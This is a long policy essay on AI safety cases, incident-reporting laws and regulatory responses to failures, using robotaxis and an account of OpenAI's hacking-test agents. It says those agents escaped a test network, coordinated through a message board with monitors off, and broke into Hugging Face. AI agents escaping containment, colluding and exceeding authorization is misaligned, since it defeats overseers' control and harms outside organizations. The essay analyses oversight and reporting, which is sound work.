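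A rate claim allows some failures but limits how often they happen. Suppose a company claims that its coding agent breaks into another organization's systems in fewer than 10 of every million runs, and the agent then breaks in once. Kalra and Paddock's test for fleets with no deaths would have required about 300,000 runs without a break-in to support the claim at 95 percent confidence.

| Total runs so far | Estimated rate per million | 95 percent upper limit | Does the evidence still support the claim? |
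|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 2.5 | 11.9 | No |
| 2 million | 0.5 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody can tell |

With one break-in in 400,000 runs, the estimated rate is far below 10 per million, but the company can no longer rule out a rate above that. One break-in doesn't refute the company's claim either. Nine would be needed to show, with the same confidence, that the true rate is above 10 per million. With one to eight break-ins, the result depends on who has the burden of proof, and in a safety case the developer has it.

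The company could revise its claim to 12 per million, if the regulator would accept that rate. It could also fix the fault and try to keep the original limit. But its 400,000 runs would then come from an older version of the agent, and it would have to argue that they were still relevant. Developers of frontier AI will face this problem often, because they replace their models quickly.

The calculation assumes that break-ins happen independently, so a company should count a coordinated episode like the Hugging Face attack as one event and report its size separately. A low average can also hide a recurring fault. If the company finds that its agent broke in because its task was impossible, it should calculate a separate break-in rate for impossible tasks, because that rate may be much higher.

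### Linking field data to claims

The self-driving industry already has a method for checking claims against experience. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires developers to use "safety performance indicators". *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that these link the safety case to data from the product in use, so developers can detect safeguards that are not working as planned. Each indicator has a measurement, a threshold and a claim that depends on the result. Koopman's strict interpretation, on the blog Safe Autonomy (2021), is that the claim is false if the measurement does not meet the threshold.

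Many published safety figures are not indicators in this sense. Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury, but the figure had no threshold and no claim depended on it. The number of illegal passes per thousand stopped school buses would be an indicator if Waymo set a limit and accepted that exceeding it would disprove the claim that its cars stop for school buses.

Slides by the safety company Edge Case Research (2020) say that indicators should check three things: whether the system behaves safely, whether the safety case's assumptions are true, and whether field data look as expected. Indicators for assumptions are especially useful because an assumption can prove false before anyone gets hurt. ExploitGym could have had several such indicators, though the thresholds here are only illustrations.

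| Claim or assumption | Indicator and threshold | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agents stay inside the test network | Unauthorized internet connections: none | Staff saw some in late May |
| Agents work alone | Messages between agents: none | Staff saw an agent using a message board in late May |
| Monitors read the agents' reasoning | Share of runs monitored: at least 99.9% | The monitors were off |

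All three indicators would have failed before the agents reached Hugging Face. But they were chosen with hindsight, and a developer choosing indicators in advance might have measured something else. Somebody also needs a clear duty to act on them, since people at OpenAI saw two of these signs and the tests still resumed.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four ways to argue that a frontier model is safe. A developer can argue that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls such as monitoring would stop it from causing one, or that it would not cause one even if it could. For much more powerful systems, a developer might rely on the judgment of AI advisers that have proved credible. The argument from incapability is the simplest, but it gets weaker as models improve, and it clearly no longer applied to hacking by OpenAI's agents.

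In *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, Korbak and colleagues (2025) use the argument from controls to argue that a hypothetical agent, used internally by a company, will not leak sensitive information. A red team, which attacks the system to find its weaknesses, builds versions of the model that deliberately try to steal data in an imitation of the company's environment. The argument rests on three claims: the red team brought out the model's full ability to steal data, the controls work at least as well in real use as in testing, and the developer extrapolates cautiously from the test results. A safety case like this for OpenAI's agents would have failed on the claim about real use, because the monitors were not running.

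*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the harder argument that a model is honest. The developer trains the model by having AI systems debate each other, then argues that a model that debates well is mostly honest and will remain so during deployment. Buhl and colleagues present this as a list of open research problems rather than a finished argument. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) borrows safety performance indicators from the self-driving industry and proposes partly automated checks to find claims in the safety case that new evidence has undermined.

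Companies have started to publish similar arguments about real models. In October 2025, Anthropic released a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work or that of others. Anthropic concluded that the risk of such sabotage contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not zero, and METR reviewed the reasoning.

None of these methods can yet support a claim about the rate of catastrophes. To show that a model causes fewer than one catastrophe per hundred million runs, a developer would need about 300 million runs without one. A popular chatbot could reach that number quickly, but ordinary conversations reveal little about rare and difficult conditions, such as a long series of impossible hacking tasks. Red-team tests create these conditions, but nobody knows how often they occur in real use.

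A developer also cannot prove that its red team found every way to cause harm. The agents in July used previously unknown software flaws, and tests of single agents would not have shown what 1,200 of them could do with a shared message board. For now, safety cases are best suited to narrow claims, such as that one model on one network, with a specified monitor running, will not escape that network without alerting staff. Someone independent still has to challenge even these claims, or the safety case may become the kind of paperwork the Nimrod Review condemned.

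### What companies must report now

California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and they define them almost identically. California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
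- A catastrophic risk, defined by the same thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act, comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This excludes tests designed to bring out such deception.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models. These are incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can choose another.

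| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 | Enforcement began August 2026 |
| Deadline for first report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general | EU AI Office and national authorities |
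| Publicity | Confidential; yearly totals from 2027 | Confidential; yearly totals from 2028 | Confidential; yearly totals from 2029 | No duty to publish reports |
| Exposure data | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not among the listed details |
| Near misses | Only some deception | Only some deception | Only some deception | Generally not |

The New York column follows the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), and the Illinois column follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the company to alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

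SB 53 was in force during the Hugging Face break-in, but it is doubtful that it required a report. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so deception is the only category of reportable incident that might apply. That category excludes deception tests, but the exclusion probably would not cover a hacking test. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but the company could argue that they had not deceived it, or that the episode did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The early signs in May were even less likely to qualify, although they would have been enough to refute a claim that agents could not get out.

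The EU code requires more detail than the state laws. On the state forms, companies give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. They may amend a report later but do not have to. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the EU code requires a chain of events, the model's role, a root cause analysis and corrective actions, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission has published a template with matching fields, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

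But the EU rules are no better at capturing near misses. The European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance on the AI Act's separate duties for high-risk systems that the Act does not require companies to report non-serious incidents. Outsiders therefore usually learn of a near miss only if the company chooses to disclose it.

The states have two other ways to learn about problems. Large developers must send officials summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. These summaries could include near misses, but the laws do not require it. From January 2028, Illinois will also require an independent audit each year (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor will have access to unredacted documents, but mainly to check that the company is following the law and its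 own safety framework, not to judge whether the framework is good enough.

### Designing a better system

The most thorough work on how to design AI incident reporting is by Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, who studied nine American industries with established systems, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. They identify seven choices:

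- what the system is for
- who sends and receives the reports
- what type of incident they cover
- how close an event must come to causing harm
- whether reporting is compulsory
- whether the person reporting stays anonymous
- what the recipient does with a report

The purpose of a reporting system affects the rest of its design. A government may want to learn how to prevent failures or to hold companies responsible for them, and Wei and Heim found that few systems manage both. People who expect a fine have a reason to keep quiet, so systems meant for learning tend to be voluntary, confidential and run by a body that cannot punish anyone.

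The usual model for reporting failures is America's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects the reports and removes names, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use them for enforcement. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. But when the railroad regulator copied it, only 23 of about 800 railroads took part. Frontier AI developers might also be reluctant to take part, because they compete fiercely and share little technical information. Anonymity would also be difficult because there are so few companies that a report's details could easily reveal its source.

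Near misses are a strong reason to try anyway. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18 percent minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1 percent major harm. If AI incidents are at all similar, laws that apply only after deaths or injuries will miss most of the evidence. Nobody has measured the proportions for AI, though, and many harmless events may reveal nothing useful.

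*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University, recommends combining compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from companies and individuals, and a simple way for the public to report problems. It proposes a common federal standard for all of these, because voluntary reporting in healthcare left out many incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. It also proposes an independent agency to investigate major incidents, much as the NTSB does for transportation.

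Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that the government could start with a small reporting system and expand it, without creating a large new agency. It mainly argues that testing before release cannot reveal everything a model will do in real use, so officials need evidence from after release to know where rules are missing. That argument applies to products, and a system limited to them would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

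The state laws mostly follow the compulsory part of the Georgetown proposal. They let members of the public report incidents too, but only those serious enough to meet the same definition. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* describes an expert meeting that favored compulsory reports of severe incidents and voluntary reports of near misses. Voluntary reporting is sensible for most near misses, but a company should have to report any event that refutes a claim in its safety case, even if it harmed nobody. Otherwise a regulator may keep relying on a claim that the company knows is false.

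### Three objections

Some people worry that reports will increase public alarm. A published list of failures gives people more examples to recall, and Wong's experiment suggests that adding statistics may not reduce the alarm much. The state laws lower this risk by keeping individual reports confidential. But secrecy can backfire, as it did for Cruise when regulators learned what it had left out.

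California's first yearly total is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The yearly totals could mislead people even without vivid details, because companies do not have to report exposure. Publishing exposure alongside the totals would let legislators and journalists check whether the rate had changed, though it would not calm everyone.

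A more serious problem is that companies may not report their failures. Wei and Heim describe how some American state laws exempted thefts of encrypted data from reporting, so companies did not report cases in which thieves also took the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. The AI laws' definition of deception leaves at least as much room for interpretation.

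Fear of lawsuits also discourages reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission has said a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A victim's lawyers may still be able to use it, however. Protecting every report from the courts would make it harder for victims to prove their cases. Protecting only reports of near misses, and only when a company files them promptly and in full, would disadvantage victims much less because a near miss by definition harms nobody.

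Penalties could help too, but New York's are small. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows fines of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones. A large developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the first fine would be less than 0.2 percent of its revenue. Reports from outsiders may be a better check, because a company takes a greater risk in hiding an incident if the victim can also report it. Hugging Face, for example, detected the July intrusion before OpenAI did.

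The final objection is that counts rise when reporting improves. Suppose a company's agents cause 1,000 failures in a year and its monitors detect 10 percent of them. The next year the agents cause 500, but better monitors detect 40 percent. Reported failures double from 100 to 200, so a regulator that judged companies by their reported totals would penalize this one, even though its agents caused fewer failures and its monitors detected a larger share of them.

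Companies could correct for this by estimating how many failures they miss. One method is to compare the failures found in two separate ways. If monitors find 80 failures, human reviewers find 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the monitors caught two-thirds of what the reviewers found. If they caught the same share of all failures, the total is about 120. In practice, monitors and reviewers probably both find the most obvious failures, which would make that estimate too low.

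Collecting reports from several sources can be useful, as a study of aircraft collisions with birds and other animals shows. It estimated that the aviation regulator's reporting systems captured 91 percent of these collisions, according to a longer version of the paper by Wei and Heim (2025). Most reports came through one main system, but air traffic staff supplied another 7 percent and added details to others. If AI companies reported how they discovered each failure, regulators could begin to estimate what share of failures gets reported.

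### What a useful report would contain

A useful report would let a regulator decide which claim had failed and whether the failure was likely to recur. The following fields would be enough. Their entries are based on what OpenAI and METR have published about the break-in.

| Field | Entry for the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Claim or assumption that failed | Agents in the test cannot reach outside systems |
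| Model and setting | Mostly one unreleased research model, taking a hacking test without many of the usual safeguards |
| Exposure | About 10,000 agents by one account, tens of thousands by another |
| Number of separate events | One coordinated episode involving about 700 agents |
| Harm, and what limited it | Agents took some private data before Hugging Face shut them out |
| Earlier signs | Message board and unauthorized internet access in late May |
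| Safeguards that failed or were off | Network isolation failed; reasoning monitors were off |
| How the company found out | An alert about its own research computers, days after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion |
| Cause, and where else it may exist | Probably training in which agents worked together; other companies' models could have the same fault |
| Revised claim and evidence | Staff will detect and stop an escape in time; drills still needed |

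Exposure should be the easiest of these fields for a company to fill in, because it can count its own runs. Outsiders have almost no way to find that number. The company should also explain what it counts as a run, since an agent working for three days has many more chances to fail than one working for three minutes. It could complete most of the other fields within New York's 72-hour deadline. The cause and the revised claim may take weeks, so the states should require follow-up reports, as the EU code does.

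## Rules for regulating after a failure

Even with a full and honest report, officials still have to decide how much the public's reaction should influence the rules. In the mid-2000s, Sunstein disagreed with Slovic and the Yale law professor Dan Kahan over whether public fear is mostly a mistake that experts should correct.

### Whether public fear should count

Sunstein would give more power to expert agencies that politicians cannot easily pressure, and have them compare the costs and benefits of each rule. The best argument for this is that people who misjudge a probability may support policies that work against their own goals. Someone who supports closing a reactor to save lives would presumably reconsider on learning that the coal plant replacing it will kill more people, so an expert who keeps the reactor open is acting on that person's values.

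Kahan's *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* quotes Sunstein's warning that even reassuring discussion of a small risk tends to heighten concern, and his suggestion that officials "change the subject". That could backfire after a real failure, when silence may look like a cover-up.

Kahan and Slovic (2006) reply in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that many fears express values. Some people object to nuclear power because they think it is wrong to leave dangerous waste to future generations. Telling them that those generations will probably find a way to handle the waste does not answer the objection. Experts know more than the public about the size of a risk, but they have no special insight into which values the law should express. Kahan and Slovic conclude that a democracy cannot simply dismiss public judgments as errors. Distrust can also be reasonable, as it was after Cruise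 withheld information, but a count of deaths does not measure it.

Kahan, Slovic and others used nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials and devices, to test whether people use feelings as a substitute for information. About 80 percent of participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, but nearly 90 percent had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. If feelings substitute for information, they should matter less to people who know more. Instead, feelings mattered more, both among participants who already knew something about nanotechnology and among those who received information before giving their opinion. Kahan does not consider this conclusive. Better-informed people may have judged the risk first and developed feelings to match. The experiment also did not test whether their judgments were accurate.

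A fear can also express a value that the law should not endorse. Kahan's example is a patient who calmly accepts larger surgical risks but fears catching HIV from the surgeon, partly out of contempt for people associated with AIDS. Kahan and colleagues also suggest that expert analysis keeps the law out of a divisive contest over whose vision of society should win, which may be the best defense of Sunstein's program.

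Both sides are right about different parts of the decision. How often a reactor or an AI agent fails is a factual question, and popular alarm is poor evidence about it. The public and its representatives should decide whether a company may expose people to a danger they never agreed to, and how much a country should spend to rule out a disaster. *Evidence-First Regulation* proposes that analysts compare costs and benefits where they can estimate them, and set out the contested value judgments in a separate table. The separation will never be complete, because people's values also affect which harms analysts decide to count.

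### Risks with no base rate

Advanced AI creates problems for both positions. A cost-benefit analysis needs a probability, and nobody can measure one for a catastrophe that has never happened. A rule that costs $10 billion a year and would prevent a catastrophe causing $10 trillion in damage is worth its cost if the chance of that catastrophe is above 0.1 percent a year. One expert may put the chance at 1 percent and another at 0.001 percent, and nobody can tell from the historical record which is right. By the same arithmetic as Kalra and Paddock's test for robotaxis, 30 years without a catastrophe would only rule out annual chances above about 10 percent, and it would take about 3,000 years to rule out chances above 0.1 percent.

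A regulator who waits for a base rate may therefore act too late. But the lack of a base rate does not justify every precaution, since anyone can make a restriction look worthwhile by imagining a large enough loss. Evidence about how a catastrophe might begin, such as agents escaping from a test, is a better basis for a decision than a guess at its overall probability.

People react mostly to failures they have seen, so public concern is an unreliable guide to how often each kind of failure happens. A vivid but minor failure can draw regulators' attention away from larger dangers. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the US AI Safety Institute, the government's technical body for AI, had a budget of $10 million for fiscal year 2024. Amazon's investment in Anthropic alone was $4 billion. If an agency that small assigns its specialists to a chatbot's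 offensive posts, few will be left to examine whether a model can hack into a power grid.

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that governments normally regulate new technologies by updating the rules as they learn. This approach suits a technology that changes quickly and about which little is known at first. It works less well against an irreversible catastrophe, because regulators would learn the most from the catastrophe itself, when it was too late to prevent it.

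### The cost of waiting

Caution has drawbacks too, and Kalra and Groves's 2017 model of self-driving cars is the best-known attempt to measure them. They ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how fast the cars would improve and people would adopt them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of these scenarios.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
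|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of American miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

RAND's *The Enemy of Good* found that waiting did not save lives in the long term under any of the conditions it explored. RAND describes its model as a way to calculate what would follow from a user's assumptions, so the results are not predictions of the future.

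Very little of the benefit comes early. Cars that are 10 percent safer and drive 5 percent of all miles would prevent 0.5 percent of road deaths, or about 185 of the roughly 37,000 in 2016. Cars that are 90 percent safer and drive 80 percent of the miles would prevent 72 percent, or nearly 27,000. Early introduction saves so many lives because it is assumed to make safe cars common sooner. In these two scenarios the cars become nearly perfect only five years apart, so most of the difference in lives saved seems to come from people starting to use them 20 years earlier.

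Waymo's record suggests that self-driving cars may not need much driving to improve. Its cars already have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers after 271 million miles, which is less than 0.01 percent of what Americans drive in a year. But Waymo runs its own fleet in a few metropolitan areas, and cars that anyone could buy and drive anywhere might need far more experience.

A public backlash could also change the result. Kalra warned that one crash by a fairly safe car might halt the industry, and thought the right safety threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Suppose a backlash after early introduction would end the technology for good, while late introduction carried no such risk. On the table's figures, early introduction would still save more lives on average unless the chance of that backlash was above 47 percent. If a backlash only delayed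 the cars until 2040, early introduction would still be the better choice.

RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of a self-driving vehicle company when the research came out, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced it. A more substantial objection is that the model adds up deaths without accounting for who dies. Koopman and Widen argue that a self-driving car must reduce total risk and also avoid driving negligently or shifting risk onto vulnerable people. A fleet that cut road deaths from 100 to 60 while raising pedestrian deaths from 15 to 25 would do very well in Kalra and Groves's model, but pedestrians would have good reason to object.

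The model's basic lesson applies to many uses of AI, since delaying a tool that diagnoses disease better than doctors would also lead to avoidable deaths. The analogy is much weaker for the most capable models. After a car crash kills a few people, the manufacturer can correct the software, but a catastrophe caused by a highly capable model might leave no chance to correct anything. Human drivers also provide a base rate for judging self-driving cars, while no human activity provides one for thousands of cooperating AI agents. Finally, Kalra and Groves could assume that cars become safer with experience, but AI developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones, so the danger may grow even as they learn to control the older models.

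### Deliberate over-reaction and under-reaction

Better analysis of costs will not help much if leaders over-react on purpose. In *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, Maor (2019) argues that leaders sometimes choose to do too much or too little, mostly when they are vulnerable to voters. Policy researchers tend to treat such responses as unintended.

*Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (Maor, 2019) defines over-reaction as a policy that imposes social costs without offsetting benefits, where the costs and benefits can be either objective or perceived. A policy can therefore be an over-reaction by one measure but not the other. Germany's nuclear phase-out, for example, cost far more than it saved, but most Germans evidently thought it worthwhile.

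A disproportionate response may even succeed. Maor's example is central banks' policies during the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which researchers struggle to explain unless they consider that the banks may have deliberately overreacted. A short suspension of a robotaxi fleet could similarly do more harm than the crashes it prevents and still be justified, if it keeps the public from rejecting the technology. This theory is hard to test because leaders seldom admit that they meant to overreact, and a leader who panicked could later claim that the overreaction was deliberate.

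Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, notes that governments responded to mine and railroad accidents with new safety rules as early as the 19th century. But in *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) reject the idea that every crisis brings new regulation, and suggest mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible exceptions. The oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes they studied had mostly led to some change, so these cases show how governments respond to a crisis but not how often they do. Major rules can also come without a crisis, as the 1990 American program to reduce acid rain did.

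Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, lists responses such as replacing officials, demanding more disclosure, raising penalties, reorganizing agencies and paying for research. Some of these can change very little, and *Policy Shock* (2017), the book that grew out of this research, describes a range from cosmetic measures that hide inaction to stricter standards. Wiener also suggests that an accident may cause more scandal in a safer society because it is more surprising. If so, preventing accidents could make over-reaction to the remaining ones more likely.

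### Thresholds set in advance

Officials can limit both kinds of error by deciding before a failure what will make them act. People are more likely to agree on a fair threshold when they do not yet know which company will cross it. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dealing with severe alerts is such a rule, though the company adopted it only after the Hugging Face break-in.

The threshold matters a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose a regulator suspends any robotaxi fleet that reaches a set number of deaths within 100 million miles. The table gives the chance of suspension for three fleets, assuming that human drivers cause 1.2 deaths over that distance and that deaths occur independently.

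| Fleet's true death rate | Suspend at 1 death | Suspend at 2 deaths | Suspend at 3 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth of the human rate | 21% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Same as the human rate | 70% | 34% | 12% |
| Five times the human rate | 99.8% | 98% | 94% |

A regulator who suspends a fleet after its first death would suspend about a fifth of the fleets that are much safer than human drivers. Waiting for a second death nearly eliminates that mistake and still catches almost all of the very dangerous fleets, but only after another person has died. If the first death exposes a fault that will recur, the regulator should act without waiting for a second.

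This approach does not work for catastrophes, because even one is too many. The threshold then has to be an earlier sign of danger, such as an agent gaining access to a computer it should not be able to reach. The main objection is that officials may choose the wrong sign, or companies may learn to stay just below the threshold without becoming safer. A regulator therefore also needs the power to act on dangers that the thresholds do not cover. It could also limit how fast a company expands, as San Francisco wanted for robotaxis, so that fewer people are exposed to a fault before anyone discovers it.

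### Suspensions with conditions for return

A suspension gives investigators time to find the cause while the danger is under control. California's suspension of Cruise is a good model because it came with conditions for getting the permits back. The order for Waymo to leave the freeways was even better targeted.

These cases show that a regulator can stop a specific danger quickly, but they give little evidence about whether companies are safer when they return. Cruise never resumed driverless service. Uber returned to public roads with stricter precautions, but it had stopped its tests voluntarily.

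The main objection to a temporary measure is that it can become permanent or outlast the reason for it. Germany temporarily shut down some of its reactors after Fukushima, and within months it decided to phase out all of them. Japan's long reactor shutdown raised electricity prices and caused deaths, so a regulator should also ask what people will use instead. Suspending a widely used AI model could disrupt hospitals and businesses that depend on it. If the developer has let people download the model, the regulator may be unable to suspend it.

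A regulator can reduce these problems by stating which activity must stop, what evidence would let it resume and when officials will decide. The conditions should be things the company can demonstrate, such as that the car stays still after hitting someone, which rules out conditions like "restore public confidence."

### Independent investigators

Governments usually set up a temporary inquiry or commission to investigate a disaster, as Bass Connections' *Regulatory Disaster Scene Investigation* notes. Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha shows that this can work well. But a government may decide not to hold an inquiry, particularly if its own conduct is in question. The Nuffield Foundation's *Public inquiries* (2026) contains a proposal for inquiries to go ahead when a case meets set criteria and the government has failed to act. One criterion is that a government or public body has failed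 in some respect, which might exclude accidents involving a new technology that no agency was responsible for.

*Policy Shock* argues for standing agencies that can identify the causes of a crisis and recommend reforms. The NTSB is the usual example. Its investigation of the Tempe crash exposed faults in Uber's software and management, whereas the criminal case led only to the safety driver's conviction. The NTSB's weakness is that other agencies can ignore its advice. For example, NHTSA did not follow its recommendation to make safety reports compulsory.

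Bennear (2014) warns that independence is necessary but not sufficient. The US Chemical Safety Board is as independent as the NTSB, but a 2014 congressional document accused its chairman of driving away all its experienced investigators, so that it could no longer issue recommendations. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Recommendations for Establishing Process Safety Investigation Boards* calls for term limits, transparent evaluation of board members and a skilled staff to prevent such problems. It also recommends clear criteria for which incidents to investigate, which would make it harder for a board to choose them based on publicity.

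An AI investigator would need legal powers that METR lacked at OpenAI, such as the power to demand records and stop a company from deleting them. Staffing would probably be its hardest problem, because the people who understand frontier models best can earn far more by building them.

### Expiry and review dates

Lawmakers who act on early evidence can require that a rule be reconsidered when more evidence is available. An expiry date ends a rule unless someone renews it, while a review date only obliges officials to reconsider it. The US Clean Air Act, for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years, but the agency has often missed the deadline. Few American programs both schedule revisions and collect the evidence for them, though some do so for aircraft and medicines.

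A review of a rule is useful only if somebody has gathered evidence of the rule's effects. *Evidence-First Regulation* proposes that each rule come with a "Learning Summary", a plan for what officials must measure after the rule takes effect. Such a plan might have filled the gap in California's chatbot law, which requires a count of crisis referrals but not of conversations.

Expiry dates do not always restrain lawmakers. Congress at first funded the Superfund cleanups for only five years but kept adding money long afterward. An expiry date can also weaken or end a good rule. Public attention to Piper Alpha faded long before every platform had an accepted safety case. If the regulations had been due to expire in 1995, oil companies would have had a strong interest in weakening them at a time when few people were paying attention.

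Expiry dates suit emergency restrictions, which the government should have to justify continuing. Review dates are better for lasting duties such as safety cases and incident reports. Five years between reviews is too long for frontier AI, because a rule could be out of date within a year. More frequent reviews would take more of regulators' time and make it harder for companies to plan.

### Drafting before a crisis

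Drafting a proposal before a failure can speed up the response and leaves time to consult engineers and look for loopholes. Britain's offshore safety rules benefited from work that began years before Piper Alpha. The main objection is that advocates may use a crisis to pass a measure that has little to do with it, as happened with Germany's nuclear phase-out. Even a relevant draft may omit the most important remedy. The American drug bill had no special controls on new drugs until the elixir deaths showed the need for them.

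Lawmakers can catch some of these problems by testing a draft on past incidents. For each one, they would ask whether the law would have applied, who would have had to act and whether that action would have addressed the cause. They should include near misses and incidents that needed no new law, because a draft that applies too broadly is also badly designed. Such a test could have helped Lieu and Moran's shutdown bill, which excludes structured testing, making it unclear whether the bill covers the break-in its sponsors cited.
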